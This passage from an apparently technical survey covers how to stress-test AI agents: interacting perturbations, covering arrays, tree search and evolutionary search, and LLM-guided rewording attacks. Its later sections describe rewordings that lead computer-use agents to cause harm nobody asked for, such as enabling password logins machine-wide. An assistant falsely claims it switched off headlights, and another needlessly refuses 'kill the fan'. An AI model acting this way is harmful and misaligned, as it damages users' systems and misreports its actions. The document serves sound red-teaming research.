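Measuring an interaction also requires a rule for predicting the success rate if the two changes don't interact. The additive rule sums the losses from each change, which works well when the losses are small but not when they are large. If an agent always succeeds on clean inputs and succeeds 40 percent of the time under each of two changes, this rule predicts a success rate of −20 percent for the pair. The product rule instead assumes that each change leaves 40 percent of successes intact regardless of the other, so it predicts 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the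 agent scores 16 percent under the pair, the interaction is zero by the product rule and +36 points by the additive rule. In the earlier example, both rules predict about 83 percent.

### What crossed experiments have found

Gupta crossed three levels of rewording with two levels of tool faults (none and medium). For an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gupta reports a success rate of 96.88 percent without rewording or faults and 84.0 percent with both at medium level. Gupta doesn't calculate the interaction between the two changes, and readers can't work it out because the study lacks a reliable success rate for faults alone. The 96.88 percent figure can't come from a single combination of levels, since each covers 80 episodes (20 tasks, two agent designs and two runs) and 96.88 percent of 80 is 77.5. It does match 155 successes in 160 episodes, the number there would be if the runs with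 and without faults had been pooled. The losses attributed to faults alone, 7.5 points for one agent design and 10.0 for the other, are also identical to those reported elsewhere in the study for rewording.

Gupta also compared single types of fault with a mixture. The agents succeeded in 93.75 percent of episodes when every fault was a rate limit (a call refused because of too many requests) and in 96.25 percent when the faults were mixed. Gupta took this as a hint that variety helps agents adapt, but the difference is two episodes out of 80. The mixed condition also does not test combined faults in the sense used here, because each faulty call draws one type of fault at random and some episodes may contain only one type.

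*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min et al., 2026) varied the quality of an agent's instructions while its tools failed at random, using 5,040 tasks built from 30 tools. Models succeeded 62.1 percent of the time when the prompt contained a workflow designed to maximise the expected success rate, 54.3 percent with a flawed workflow and 50.8 percent with a prompt to reason step by step. The 7.8-point gap between the two workflows measures the effect of instruction quality when tools are unreliable. Measuring the interaction would also require the gap when tools always work. If that gap were also 7.8 points, the effects of bad instructions and bad tools would be additive.

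Wang and colleagues report results for user noise and tool noise separately. If the drops in success rate from each add up, GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench with both kinds of noise would be 0.72 + 0.61 − 0.81 = 0.52, but they report no combined measurement to test this prediction.

Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pairs of perturbations. They tested five pairs on all seven models at medium and heavy severity. The pairs were a renamed tool with an unavailable service, vaguer tool descriptions with a distracting request, similar-looking tools with competing answers in the tool's reply, a contradictory request with the same competing answers, and an incomplete request with unstable tool behaviour. With both perturbations, average success was 0.448 at medium severity and 0.200 at heavy severity. With only the more harmful perturbation from each pair, it was 0.621 and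 0.292, so the pair was usually worse than either perturbation alone.

They describe this as a negative interaction, but their yardstick is the weaker of the two single scores, and two changes that act independently would also fall below it. Their averages permit a rough check against the additive and product rules, using the overall clean rate of 0.979:

| Severity | More harmful change alone | Less harmful change alone | Additive prediction | Product prediction | Measured together |
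|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.621 | 0.887 | 0.529 | 0.563 | 0.448 |
| Heavy | 0.292 | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.215 | 0.200 |

At medium severity, success with both changes is 8 points below the additive prediction and about 11 points below the product prediction, which supports a real negative interaction. At heavy severity, it is close to the product prediction and well above the additive one, so the two changes may cause failures mostly independently. These comparisons are approximate because the single-change and paired scores may come from different tasks, and multiplying average success rates is not the same as averaging the products for each task.

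The effects varied by pair and were most negative for the two that included competing answers in the tool's reply, perhaps because a model that is already unsure which tool or request is right has less information for choosing between answers. In two cases, scores were higher under the pair than under its more harmful perturbation alone, by 11 points for vague descriptions with a distracting request at heavy severity and by 8 points for an incomplete request with unstable tools at medium severity. Zheng and colleagues attribute these reversals to scores already near the floor, or to error messages that made the problem more obvious. Each model ran only 16 tasks per pair and severity, so chance may also have contributed.

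The choice of pairs limits what we can conclude from the averages. The experiment on all seven models covers only five of the 73 possible pairs of subtypes from different families. Zheng and colleagues left out pairs that drove almost every model to zero, because these can't be used to tell which model is better, and pairs that made no sense together, such as corrupting a reply that a fault has already replaced with an error. Both decisions are reasonable for comparing models, but a worst-case test is meant to find valid pairs that bring every model to zero.

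### Covering arrays

Crossing everything soon becomes too expensive. Software testers have long used a cheaper design called a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. For the four on/off changes to the rebooking agent, five tests are enough:

| Test | Reworded request | Renamed tool | Delayed reply | Irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | off | off | off | off |
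| 0111 | off | on | on | on |
| 1011 | on | off | on | on |
| 1101 | on | on | off | on |
| 1110 | on | on | on | off |

For any two columns, all four possibilities (both off, both on, and each on without the other) occur somewhere in the list. The full set has 16 tests. The reduction grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten on/off changes have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every pair of settings, one clean and five with six changes each. If each of the ten has four settings, the full set has more than a million tests, while the array needs at least 16 because a single pair of changes has 16 combinations of settings.

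The five tests would catch the rebooking agent's double payment. The agent will almost certainly fail 0111 and 1110, which both include the renamed tool and the delay. It will probably pass 1011, which omits only the renamed tool, and 1101, which omits only the delay. Those results point to the pair as the cause, and the tester can confirm it by running 0110, with only those two changes on.

Suppose that the agent fails only under 1100, when the request is reworded and the tool renamed but the reply is prompt and there is no irrelevant document. Perhaps the new wording and name lead it to submit the reservation change without checking the fare, while a delay or an extra document prompts it to read the reservation again. The array contains two tests with the first two changes on, 1101 and 1110, but each also includes a change that prevents the failure, so the agent passes all five tests. The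 failure depends on all four settings, because the first two changes have to be on and the other two off. The reversals that Zheng and colleagues observed suggest that adding a change may also prevent failures in practice. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that decoy tools slightly raised the average score of one large model, though by an amount well within the margin of error.

If a pair of changes lowers an agent's success rate to 60 percent, two rows that contain the pair will both pass 36 percent of the time, so each row needs repeated runs. Even then, the array can find failures but can't measure interactions, because five success rates are too few to estimate four separate effects and six pairwise interactions. The array works best as a first pass or as a low-compute baseline that an automated search should outperform.

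### How many changes a failure needs

Covering arrays rely on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few factors. This assumption comes from conventional software, where a failure often occurs only when a few explicit conditions are met. For example, a booking program might miscalculate a refund only if the ticket is for a child and the currency has no decimal places. In the early 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed fault reports for medical devices, a web browser and a web server, among other systems. Most of the failures required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six.

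A language model has no such list of conditions. Each choice it makes depends on everything in its context, so many small disturbances could add up to a failure that no two of them would cause. An agent that fails only when at least eight of ten changes are on would pass all six tests in the array for ten changes, because none of them has more than six on. Adding one test with all ten on would expose the failure. But an agent often fails through one bad decision, such as submitting a form twice, and a couple of misleading cues may be enough to cause it. The question seems unsettled for agents, because answering it would take crossed experiments with three or more changes, and the published ones stop at two.

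Some evidence comes from simpler neural networks. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) studied whether results with one or two input changes could predict results with three or four, using four image classifiers and one text classifier. In an example with three image changes (contrast, scale and blur), each either off or at one of five strengths, there are 216 combinations. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. A tester would run the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predict the other 125.

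If the changes act independently, a classifier's accuracy under all of them should equal the product of its accuracies under each one. For example, a classifier that is always right on unchanged inputs, and right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time under three separate changes, should be right 50.4 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) under all three. Arif and colleagues propose checking independence by comparing measured results for pairs of changes with the products of the single results, using a chi-squared test to see whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Where the changes depend on one another, they train a second model on the single and paired results to predict the rest. This model estimated robustness to three and four changes with an aggregate error below 7 percent and reduced the number of classifier runs by 60 to 80 percent.

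That is encouraging for estimating average performance. But the aggregate score is a mean over 125 combinations, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and one disastrous combination would barely change it. If 124 combinations had a success rate of 80 percent and one had a rate of zero, the mean would be 79.4 percent. A method could predict that mean almost perfectly and still miss the worst combination.

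Testing every pair of changes can still miss a failure that occurs only when three are combined. Arif and colleagues argue that if three changes are independent in pairs, all three together are probably independent under realistic conditions. That may usually be true, but pairwise independence doesn't guarantee it. An agent could succeed 98 percent of the time with any one or two of three changes and fail every time with all three, and tests of pairs would not detect the failure.

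Cost is another obstacle to using the method on agents. A robustness test of a classifier typically runs it thousands of times, which is cheap when each run is one image or sentence. At Claude Opus 4.1's $3.61 an episode, running 1,000 episodes for each of the 91 tests would cost about $330,000. Running fewer episodes would save money but make the independence check less sensitive. With 16 episodes per condition, the check could easily miss the invented interaction of −28 points.

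### What family averages hide

Experiments usually report one success rate for each family of perturbations. Those rates only loosely constrain the per-task worst case, which is the share of tasks that the agent passes under every family. For example, an agent might pass 100 tasks in clean conditions and fail 8 of them under each of twelve families, for a success rate of 92 percent per family. If the same 8 tasks fail each time, the worst case is also 92 percent. If each family breaks 8 tasks that no other family breaks, 96 tasks fail at least once and the worst case is 4 percent.

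Real agents fall between these extremes. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the losses from different families correlate across tasks and models, after adjusting for clean performance, and found correlations between 0.13 and 0.66. The families thus tend to hurt some of the same tasks, but each also hurts tasks that others don't, so the per-task worst case is probably well below the score for the worst family.

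The data don't support a precise figure because each model ran each perturbed task only once, and taking the lowest of twelve single runs would make even a stable agent look fragile. Running each version more times would fix this, but each repeat would require another 300 episodes per model on each benchmark.

The published results of *ToolRobustBench* put an upper bound on worst-case success. At heavy severity, the seven models together solved only one of the 48 tasks with information missing from the tool's reply. Each model's worst-case success rate over the heavy perturbations, measured from single runs, is therefore at most 1 in 48, or about 2 percent, although average success at that severity is 49 percent. However, the annotator could not recover the answer in 13 of 20 sampled cases of this subtype, so the 2 percent may reflect impossible tasks more than fragile models. If testers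 publish the result of every task under every perturbation, readers can remove the doubtful cases and recalculate the minimum.

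## How automated search looks for a breaking combination

A covering array fixes its list of tests before the first episode runs, whereas an automated search uses the results so far to choose the next combination. If renaming a tool makes the rebooking agent behave oddly, the search can use more of its remaining tests on combinations that include the new name.

### The search loop

Most searches repeat the same steps:

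1. Start from a current combination, often the clean run.
2. List the allowed moves, such as adding a perturbation, removing one or raising its severity.
3. Make one move and run several episodes under the new combination.
4. Apply the success check to each episode.
5. Turn the results into a score that rises as the agent gets closer to failure.
6. Use all the scores so far to choose the next move.

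The loop stops when it finds a breaking combination, runs out of untested combinations or uses up its search budget (the episodes, model calls or dollars the tester allows). A tester who wants the worst-case success rate must continue the search after the first breaking combination, because a worse one may exist.

Search methods differ mainly in the last step. Evolutionary methods alter and recombine the highest-scoring combinations. Model-guided methods, such as the one in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), have a language model analyse the last episode and refine the next change. Monte Carlo tree search, explained below, records the moves in a tree and divides the search between promising branches and those it has explored less.

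### Why the score matters

The simplest score is the share of episodes that fail, but for the rebooking agent it gives the search almost no guidance. With only the renamed tool, the agent fails 2 percent of the time, so five episodes have about a 90 percent chance of showing no failures. The same is true of the delay, the rewording and the irrelevant document. When each change scores zero on its own, the scores don't favor pairing the renamed tool with the delay, and the search will find that pair only by chance.

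A graded score also distinguishes between successful episodes. The tester might give one point when the passenger pays twice, half a point when the passenger pays once but the agent finishes without checking the reservation, and zero otherwise. If the new tool name makes the agent skip the check, renaming the tool scores above zero even when every episode passes. That score can lead the search to combine the new name with other changes.

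Adaptive stress testing, a search method built around scores of this kind, comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find the most likely ways that simulated planes could nearly collide.

The search in that study chose disturbances, such as a pilot's turn or climb, at each step of a simulated encounter. It received a fixed bonus if the planes came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise it lost points equal to the smallest distance between the planes. A pass at 600 feet therefore scored better than an equally likely pass at 5,000 feet, although neither was a failure. Lee and colleagues say that a suitable measure of distance can greatly speed up the search, because without one all the harmless runs look alike.

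The score also included the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. Lee and colleagues added this because a search can nearly always reach some failure, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among all the paths that end in failure, the most probable scores highest.

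Weighting a combination's score by its probability serves a different goal from finding the worst case. In the earlier traffic estimate, the renamed tool and the delay coincide once in 5,000 episodes. A combination that occurs once in a million episodes and makes the agent fail every time would score lower than this pair, even though it does more damage when it occurs. A tester who wants the worst-case success rate should leave probabilities out of the score and exclude unfair combinations when defining the perturbation set.

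For most agents, success or failure is known only at the end of an episode. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) handles this problem in aviation software by collecting the disturbances during a run and evaluating the software once, at the end. Other searches measure closeness to failure differently. *CONTRA* (2026) scores configurations of a tool-using agent by how close they come to triggering a chosen malicious action. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), which adds distracting text to multiple-choice questions, bases its score on the tested model's success rate, with a penalty for long chains of additions.

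A graded score can also steer the search away from failures. Suppose a tester scores the rebooking agent by its number of tool calls, assuming that a confused agent makes more calls. An irrelevant document might lead the agent to reread the reservation several times, which would raise the score but also prevent the double payment. The search would then concentrate on combinations that make the agent more careful.

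### A search over 240 settings

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to language models that make driving decisions. At each step of a simulated highway drive, the model reads a description of the position, speed, acceleration and lane of its own car and the five nearest vehicles. The prompt also asks for a conservative or an aggressive driving style and can include three examples of past decisions. The model replies with one of five actions: merge left, merge right, stay as it is, accelerate or decelerate.

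The search has nine moves. Two of them set the driving style, four remove one of the sensor sources, one removes the examples, one adds noise to the sensor readings and one shuffles the order of the details. Each of the four sensor sources can be present or absent, but at least one must remain, which leaves 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 possibilities. The driving style, the examples, the noise and the order each have two options, so the total is

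15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 settings

Chakraborty and colleagues studied each model on 20 driving moments and collected five answers per setting at each moment. Testing all 240 settings would therefore take 240 × 5 × 20 = 24,000 answers per model. They estimated this would cost $95 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices.

That is cheap because each answer is a single decision. At the per-episode costs given earlier for the τ-bench airline tasks, 24,000 complete episodes would cost about $5,000 with DeepSeek V3 and $87,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. The small space is useful for research, though, because Chakraborty and colleagues could search all of it and compare the result with partial searches.

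Not all 240 settings are strictly perturbations. Changing the style from conservative to aggressive changes what the operator is asking for, so the right action may change too. In 48 settings, the prompt gives neither position nor lane, so the model can't tell where the other cars are. Sensors do fail this way, and it is useful to know how a model reacts, but a poor choice made without that information is weak evidence of fragility.

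### Three scores for the same five answers

To score a setting, Chakraborty and colleagues freeze the simulation at one moment, generate five prompts with that setting, and collect one action for each. The five prompts differ if the setting includes noise or shuffling. Otherwise they are identical, and any difference between the actions comes from the model's random choice of words.

Two of the three scores measure how much the five answers disagree. Let C<sub>a</sub> be the number of times the model chose action a. With five answers and five possible actions, the normalised entropy is

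H = −(1/log 5) Σ<sub>a</sub> (C<sub>a</sub>/5) log(C<sub>a</sub>/5)

where an action that the model never chose adds nothing. The other measure, which they call action diversity, is

D = (1/0.8<sup>5</sup>) Π<sub>a</sub> (1 − C<sub>a</sub>/5)

H and D are both 0 when all five answers agree and 1 when all five differ. If the model accelerates three times, decelerates once and merges once, H is 0.59 and D is 0.78. Diversity (D) rises faster than H at first. A three-to-two split between two actions already gives a D of 0.73, while H is only a little above 0.4.

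The third score, L, is the negative of the simulator's average reward for the five actions. That reward increases with speed and includes a penalty for collisions. Of the three, only L measures how good the actions are, but it requires access to the simulator's reward, which a tester may not have.

The search is rewarded for the change in score after each move, not for the score itself. If the score starts at 0, rises to 0.5 at one setting and then to 0.8 at the next, the rewards are +0.5 and +0.3, which add up to the score of the last setting.

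In one published example, for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, diversity changed erratically as perturbations were combined. It was 0.87 with the conservative style and no examples. Also shuffling the details cut it to 0, a reward of −0.87, and then removing the lane information raised it to 0.94. A search that abandoned a branch whenever diversity fell would never have reached the last setting by this route. The example also supports the earlier suspicion about covering arrays, that one change can hide the effect of others.

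### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search stores its results in a tree. The root is the starting point, each branch is a move, and each node is the setting produced by the moves leading to it. Each iteration has four stages.

**Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average total reward so far after making move a at node s, N(s) is the number of visits to that node, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a there. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second, the exploration bonus, favours moves that have been tried less often. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms and has to suit the scale of the score. Lee and colleagues used 100 for a score that included distances between aircraft. With scores between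 0 and 1, the same constant would make the bonus far outweigh the differences in Q between moves.

**Expansion.** When the search reaches a setting that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node.

In the evaluation step, the search runs the model under the new setting, then usually continues with a rollout, a series of random moves to a fixed depth. It tests the model under each setting reached along the way.

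**Backing up.** The search adds up the rewards and updates the averages for every move it followed through the tree.

With many possible moves, a search could end before it tries any of them twice. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new move at a node only when the number already tried there is less than k × N(s)<sup>α</sup>, where N(s) is the number of visits to the node and k and α are constants. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, so a node with 100 visits can have about 25 branches. On most visits, the search returns to a move it has already tried, which improves the estimate of that move's value.

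The search also saves model calls by storing the five answers the first time it reaches a setting and reusing them after that. This helps because many paths lead to each setting. For example, removing position and then speed gives the same setting as removing speed and then position. Chakraborty and colleagues count 17,320 sequences of moves, but some of these remove all four sensor sources. Excluding those leaves 12,232 sequences, which lead to only 240 settings.

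### Three iterations on the rebooking agent

The following numbers are invented. The search can apply at most two of the four changes and runs five episodes per combination. It uses the graded score from earlier, which gives half a point for a skipped check and one point for a double payment. The clean run scores 0. The constants are c = 0.2, k = 1 and α = 0.5, so the number of branches at a node can grow roughly with the square root of its visits.

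In the first iteration, the root has no branches, so the search picks the renamed tool at random. All five episodes succeed, but the agent skips the check in four of them, so the score is 4 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.4. The rollout then adds the irrelevant document, and the score falls to 0.3. The rewards are +0.4 and −0.1, so the search records their sum, 0.3, as the value of the renamed tool.

On the second visit, progressive widening allows another branch, because the one existing branch is below the limit of √2. The search picks the delay, which scores 0.1. The rollout adds the rewording and the score stays at 0.1, so the delay gets a value of 0.1.

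On the third visit, the root has two branches, and 2 is more than √3, so the search must choose between them:

| First move | Average reward | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool | 0.30 | 0.2 × √(log 3 / 1) = 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Delayed reply | 0.10 | 0.2 × √(log 3 / 1) = 0.21 | 0.31 |

The search follows the renamed tool and randomly draws the delay as a new second move. The passenger pays twice in all five episodes, so the score is 1. The average for the renamed tool rises to (0.3 + 1.0)/2 = 0.65. The search has found the breaking combination after testing five perturbed combinations, or 25 episodes.

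Luck played a part, because the random draw could just as easily have been the rewording or the irrelevant document. But the renamed tool would probably have kept the higher total, and the search would have had another chance to add the delay each time it returned to that tool. With a pass/fail score, the first two iterations would most likely have produced only zeros, and the search would have been as likely to build on the delay as on the renamed tool.

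The search ranks branches by their average scores, so it may neglect a branch that contains one disastrous combination among many harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also found that the best path was likely to occur during a rollout, and the tree does not store rollouts. Their program therefore keeps a separate record of the highest-scoring path so far.

### What the driving study found

Chakraborty and colleagues searched with three small open models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Dolphin 3.0 and Qwen 3 with 8 billion each. From earlier drives, they chose the 20 moments whose descriptions were least alike. The "Whole" search ran 1,000 iterations over the entire space. Two shorter searches each visited about 60 settings, a quarter of the total. "Deep" ran 64 iterations with up to seven moves, and "Shallow" ran 100 with up to five.

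With entropy as the score, the model gave at least three different actions in its five answers under this share of the visited settings, averaged over the 20 moments:

| Model | Whole | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Llama and Dolphin were unstable under more than half of the settings, and Qwen under about a quarter. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the partial searches describe a model about as well as the full search does, and these figures support that.

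These averages don't show that the search is good at finding bad settings. If it were, a partial search should visit a larger share of unstable settings than the space as a whole contains. The two shares are almost the same, as we would expect from 60 settings chosen at random. The search may still have found the most extreme settings sooner than random choice would, but the averages don't measure that.

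In a later version of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues compare the guided search directly with two baselines, using Qwen and the entropy score. One baseline picks settings at random without repeating any, and the other builds a tree with random moves. The guided search runs until it has visited about 120 of the 240 settings for each driving moment. Picking 120 at random should find about half of the unstable settings, so the guided search is worth using only if it finds clearly more than half.

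A score based on disagreement can miss a risky choice that the model makes consistently, as the published results for one driving moment show. Llama's answers disagreed completely under the conservative style with noise and without speed or lane data. Llama accelerated all five times under the aggressive style with noise and only speed data left. The second setting is perfectly stable by the disagreement scores, even though Llama had no information about where the other cars were.

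Five answers are also too few to show that a model always chooses the same action. A model that chooses between two actions with equal probability will give five identical answers one time in sixteen. If a model behaved like that under all 240 settings, about 15 settings would look perfectly stable by chance. The cache makes these errors permanent because returning to a setting retrieves the same five answers. The fresh re-test described earlier therefore has to bypass the cache.

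### From uncertain answers to crashes

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict bad driving. For each new moment, they looked up the most similar of the 20 stored trees and applied the setting that tree rated best or worst. Qwen drove ten complete episodes this way. With trees built on entropy, reward did not clearly differ between the supposedly good and bad prompts. Trees built on diversity gave a similar result, so settings that made the model's answers less consistent did not reliably make it drive worse.

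The reward-based score, L, had more effect. Prompts chosen for a high immediate reward did earn it, but they also led to crashes because the simulator rewards speed and the car went too fast. A decision can earn a high reward at one step and cause an accident several steps later. Prompts chosen to be bad did not consistently cause crashes, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to having only 20 stored moments to match against new ones.

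The rebooking agent's second submission may also look reasonable when the agent makes it. Scoring the whole episode would catch such delayed failures, but each test would require a full run of the agent.

The searches never measured an agent's success probability on a complete task, so the settings they found are not breaking combinations as defined here. The models were also much smaller than those behind current agents. Preliminary tests with Qwen in two other simulations had the same limits. In a crowd-navigation task, many settings led the model to steer a robot away from its goal, towards people or above the speed limit. At one moment in a moon-landing task, removing the position data consistently lowered the reward, which is unsurprising because the task requires landing at a particular spot.

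## Guided search compared with random and combinatorial testing

Guided search takes more work to build than random search, so it is worth building only if it finds failures that random search would miss with the same amount of testing. The largest comparisons come from BMW and the Technical University of Munich. In *STELLAR* (2026), Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues tested chat models and assistants that recommend places to drivers. Their *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) adds car controls and a reward for finding varied failures. Both studies use evolutionary search.

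### Breeding combinations

Evolutionary search keeps a population of combinations, scores each one, builds new ones from the best and repeats. The tester first encodes each combination as a row of settings. For the rebooking agent, the four on/off digits of the covering array are enough.

Suppose the population includes 0100 (the renamed tool alone) and 1010 (the reworded request and the delay), which score 0.4 and 0.1 under the graded score from the tree-search example. Selection often works as a tournament, in which the search draws a few members at random and keeps the best as a parent. Crossover then swaps settings between two parents. If these two swap their third digit, their children are 1000 and 0110. The second child combines the renamed tool with the delay, which makes the passenger pay twice. Mutation changes a few settings at random, so the search can also reach settings that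 no parent has.

Crossover works well when each part of a failing combination raises the score a little on its own, because selection then keeps the parts long enough for crossover to combine them.

Sorokin and colleagues encode a request's style (such as politeness or slang), its content and its perturbations, which include missing words, filler words and words that sound alike. They represent ordered settings, such as a restaurant's rating, as numbers that crossover can blend. Crossover swaps unordered settings, such as the type of venue, without blending them because they have no intermediate values. Rules remove impossible combinations, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop, and a language model writes a request that fits the remaining settings. Two experts reviewed 50 of these navigation requests and judged 93.5 percent valid on average.

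A guided search tends to settle on one weakness and keep producing variations of it unless it also favours diversity. Sorokin and colleagues discard any new request whose text is too similar to an existing one. The later version of their method also stores failures in an archive and rewards new requests for differing from them. In each generation, it replaces some of the lowest-scoring requests with new random ones. A "greedy" variant draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one least similar to the archived failures.

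### What two hours of searching found

The later study covers five systems. SafeQA is a bare language model that receives harmful requests and should refuse them. NaviQA-I and NaviQA-II look up and recommend venues. NaviQA-I uses a public dataset, while NaviQA-II is a BMW product that uses live data. CarQA-I and CarQA-II are the closest to agents because they change the state of a simulated car, including its windows, lights and seat heating. All five systems handle one request at a time, and none carries out a long task such as rebooking a flight.

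Sorokin and colleagues ran eight language models in 18 pairings of model and system. Every method had two hours per run and six runs per pairing. The combinatorial baseline was four-way testing, which extends the covering array from pairs of settings to groups of four. These are the average numbers of failures per run, averaged again over the models in each system:

| System | Guided | Guided, greedy diversity | Four-way | Random |
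|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 207 | 120 | 83 | 77 |
| NaviQA-I | 136 | 91 | 48 | 50 |
| NaviQA-II | 196 | 147 | 122 | 125 |
| CarQA-I | 90 | 50 | 57 | 25 |

Plain guided search found between 1.6 and 3.6 times as many failures as random search. This fits the earlier study by Sorokin and colleagues, which found up to 4.3 times as many failures as the baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average. Four-way testing found about as many failures as random search except on CarQA-I. There it found far more, and it beat the diversity-seeking search with two of the three models.

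Guided search mostly loses its advantage on CarQA-II, BMW's own car-control prototype and the system most like a commercial agent. The greedy search averaged 147 failures and four-way testing 138. Random search, which is much simpler, averaged 144. Guided methods did significantly better with only one of the three models, GPT-4o.

Sorokin and colleagues report over a million tests, but their design implies roughly half a million, from 576 runs of about 900 tests each. The 576 runs match the 48 days of computing they report. The failure counts don't depend on the total number of tests.

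A bigger problem for worst-case testing is that the search can change the task as well as the perturbations. It selects which venue the driver wants, or which kind of harmful request to make. If an assistant can never find Thai cafés, the search can collect hundreds of failures by asking for them, whether or not the request is misspelled. The results therefore measure how efficiently each method finds failing requests, but give little evidence of how much the perturbations contributed. To measure that, a tester would have to rerun each failing request without the perturbations.

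Some of the perturbed requests also look unfair. In one CarQA-II test, a passenger asked the car to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C. The study lists this as an unnecessary question, but without "to", the request literally asks for a drop of 25 degrees, so checking seems sensible. Other failures are clearer. One assistant refused to "kill the fan", probably because a safety filter reacted to the verb, and another said it had switched off headlights that were still on.

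### A language model that learns from each failed attempt

Unlike an evolutionary search, which can only use settings that its designer listed in advance, a language model can invent new wording. It can also use what happened in the last episode to decide what to try next. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* applies this approach to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. These agents are the closest to the rebooking agent of the systems in this section, since they act over many steps and can do real damage.

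The study starts from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Given a task and its starting screen, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. This produced 361 starting points, or seeds, from 66 tasks. The agent then carries out the reworded task. One model uses the screenshots to summarise what the agent did, and another judges whether the agent caused harm that the user hadn't asked for. If the agent caused no such harm, the rewording model uses the record of earlier attempts to write a new version, up to ten times per seed.

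Before each new version runs, judge models check it against six criteria. Among other things, it must sound like something a real user would ask, have a realistic safe reading and not tell the agent to do the harmful thing. A version that fails goes back for revision. Removing this check substantially reduced both the quality of the rewordings and the rate of harm. However, the check depends on the judges' reliability, and the three models in the panel agreed only moderately across 1,271 evaluations.

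With GPT-5 writing the rewordings, the search produced harm for this share of seeds:

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several apps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The Opus figures come from a random sample of 60 seeds per column. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks on which the agent did no harm in five runs with the original wording. In one example, a user asked for a new account with limited remote access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine.

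With ten attempts per seed, a search can also succeed through repetition alone. Suppose the first rewording caused harm 12 percent of the time and none of the later versions was any more effective. Ten attempts would then produce harm for 72 percent of seeds, and 83 percent of those successes would come after the first attempt. The study reports similar figures for Haiku on operating-system tasks, where 72.5 percent of seeds led to harm and 69 to 86 percent of successes needed at least one revision. The feedback may still have helped, since the method did substantially better than two adaptations of an earlier rewording technique on the same seeds. To measure what the feedback adds, a tester would have to run the first rewording ten times and compare the results with those of the guided search.

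These rewordings also only partly fit the definition of a perturbation used here. Many work by leaving a limit unstated, as when a vague request to clean up files leads the agent to delete too many. If the vaguer instruction really permits more than the original did, the correct outcome has changed. Requiring the instruction to have a realistic safe reading reduces this problem but does not remove it.

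The researchers then took 117 rewordings that people had confirmed as causing harm with Haiku or Opus and tried each one three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0 and 53.8 percent of the rewordings caused harm at least once, and the figure for Operator was 48.7 percent. Rewordings that had worked on Opus mostly transferred better than those that had worked on Haiku. A tester can therefore search on one agent and try the results on another without repeating the search. However, counting rewordings that cause harm at least once in three runs doesn't show how often each one does so. Operator's figure could mean that about half the rewordings always cause harm, or that all of them cause it about a fifth of the time. Operator's worst-case success rate, meaning how often it avoids harm on the worst rewording, would be 0 percent in the first case and about 80 percent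 in the second.

### When the search exploits the success check

A guided search optimizes the score it is given, including any errors in that score. Suppose 5 percent of an assistant's answers are wrong, and a judge model flags 90 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. Among 1,000 random tests, it would flag 45 real failures and about 48 false ones. A guided search would then create new tests from both groups. If the judge tends to flag correct answers when a test contains slang, slang will become more common in the tests, and the number of reported failures will rise even if the assistant makes no more mistakes.

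GPT-4o-mini, the judge in both evolutionary studies, had F1 scores of 0.79 on safety, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car-control responses. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed failures. The car-control tests also use code to compare the car's final state with the requested one, much as τ-bench checks its database. But a low score from the judge fails a test even when the final state is correct, so the search can still favor inputs that the judge scores wrongly.

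The navigation check is less reliable. Its score is weighted 55 percent for relevance, 30 percent for conciseness and 15 percent for offering a next step, and any score below 0.75 counts as a failure. An answer with full marks for relevance and the next step but none for conciseness scores 0.70, so a correct recommendation can fail for being long-winded. Human raters agreed only moderately on which answers were long-winded. In the earlier study, one group of failures on NaviQA-II consisted of calls to the system that didn't go through, and guided search accounted for 91 percent of them. Either certain requests crash the system, which would be a useful finding, or guided search ran during more outages than the other methods.

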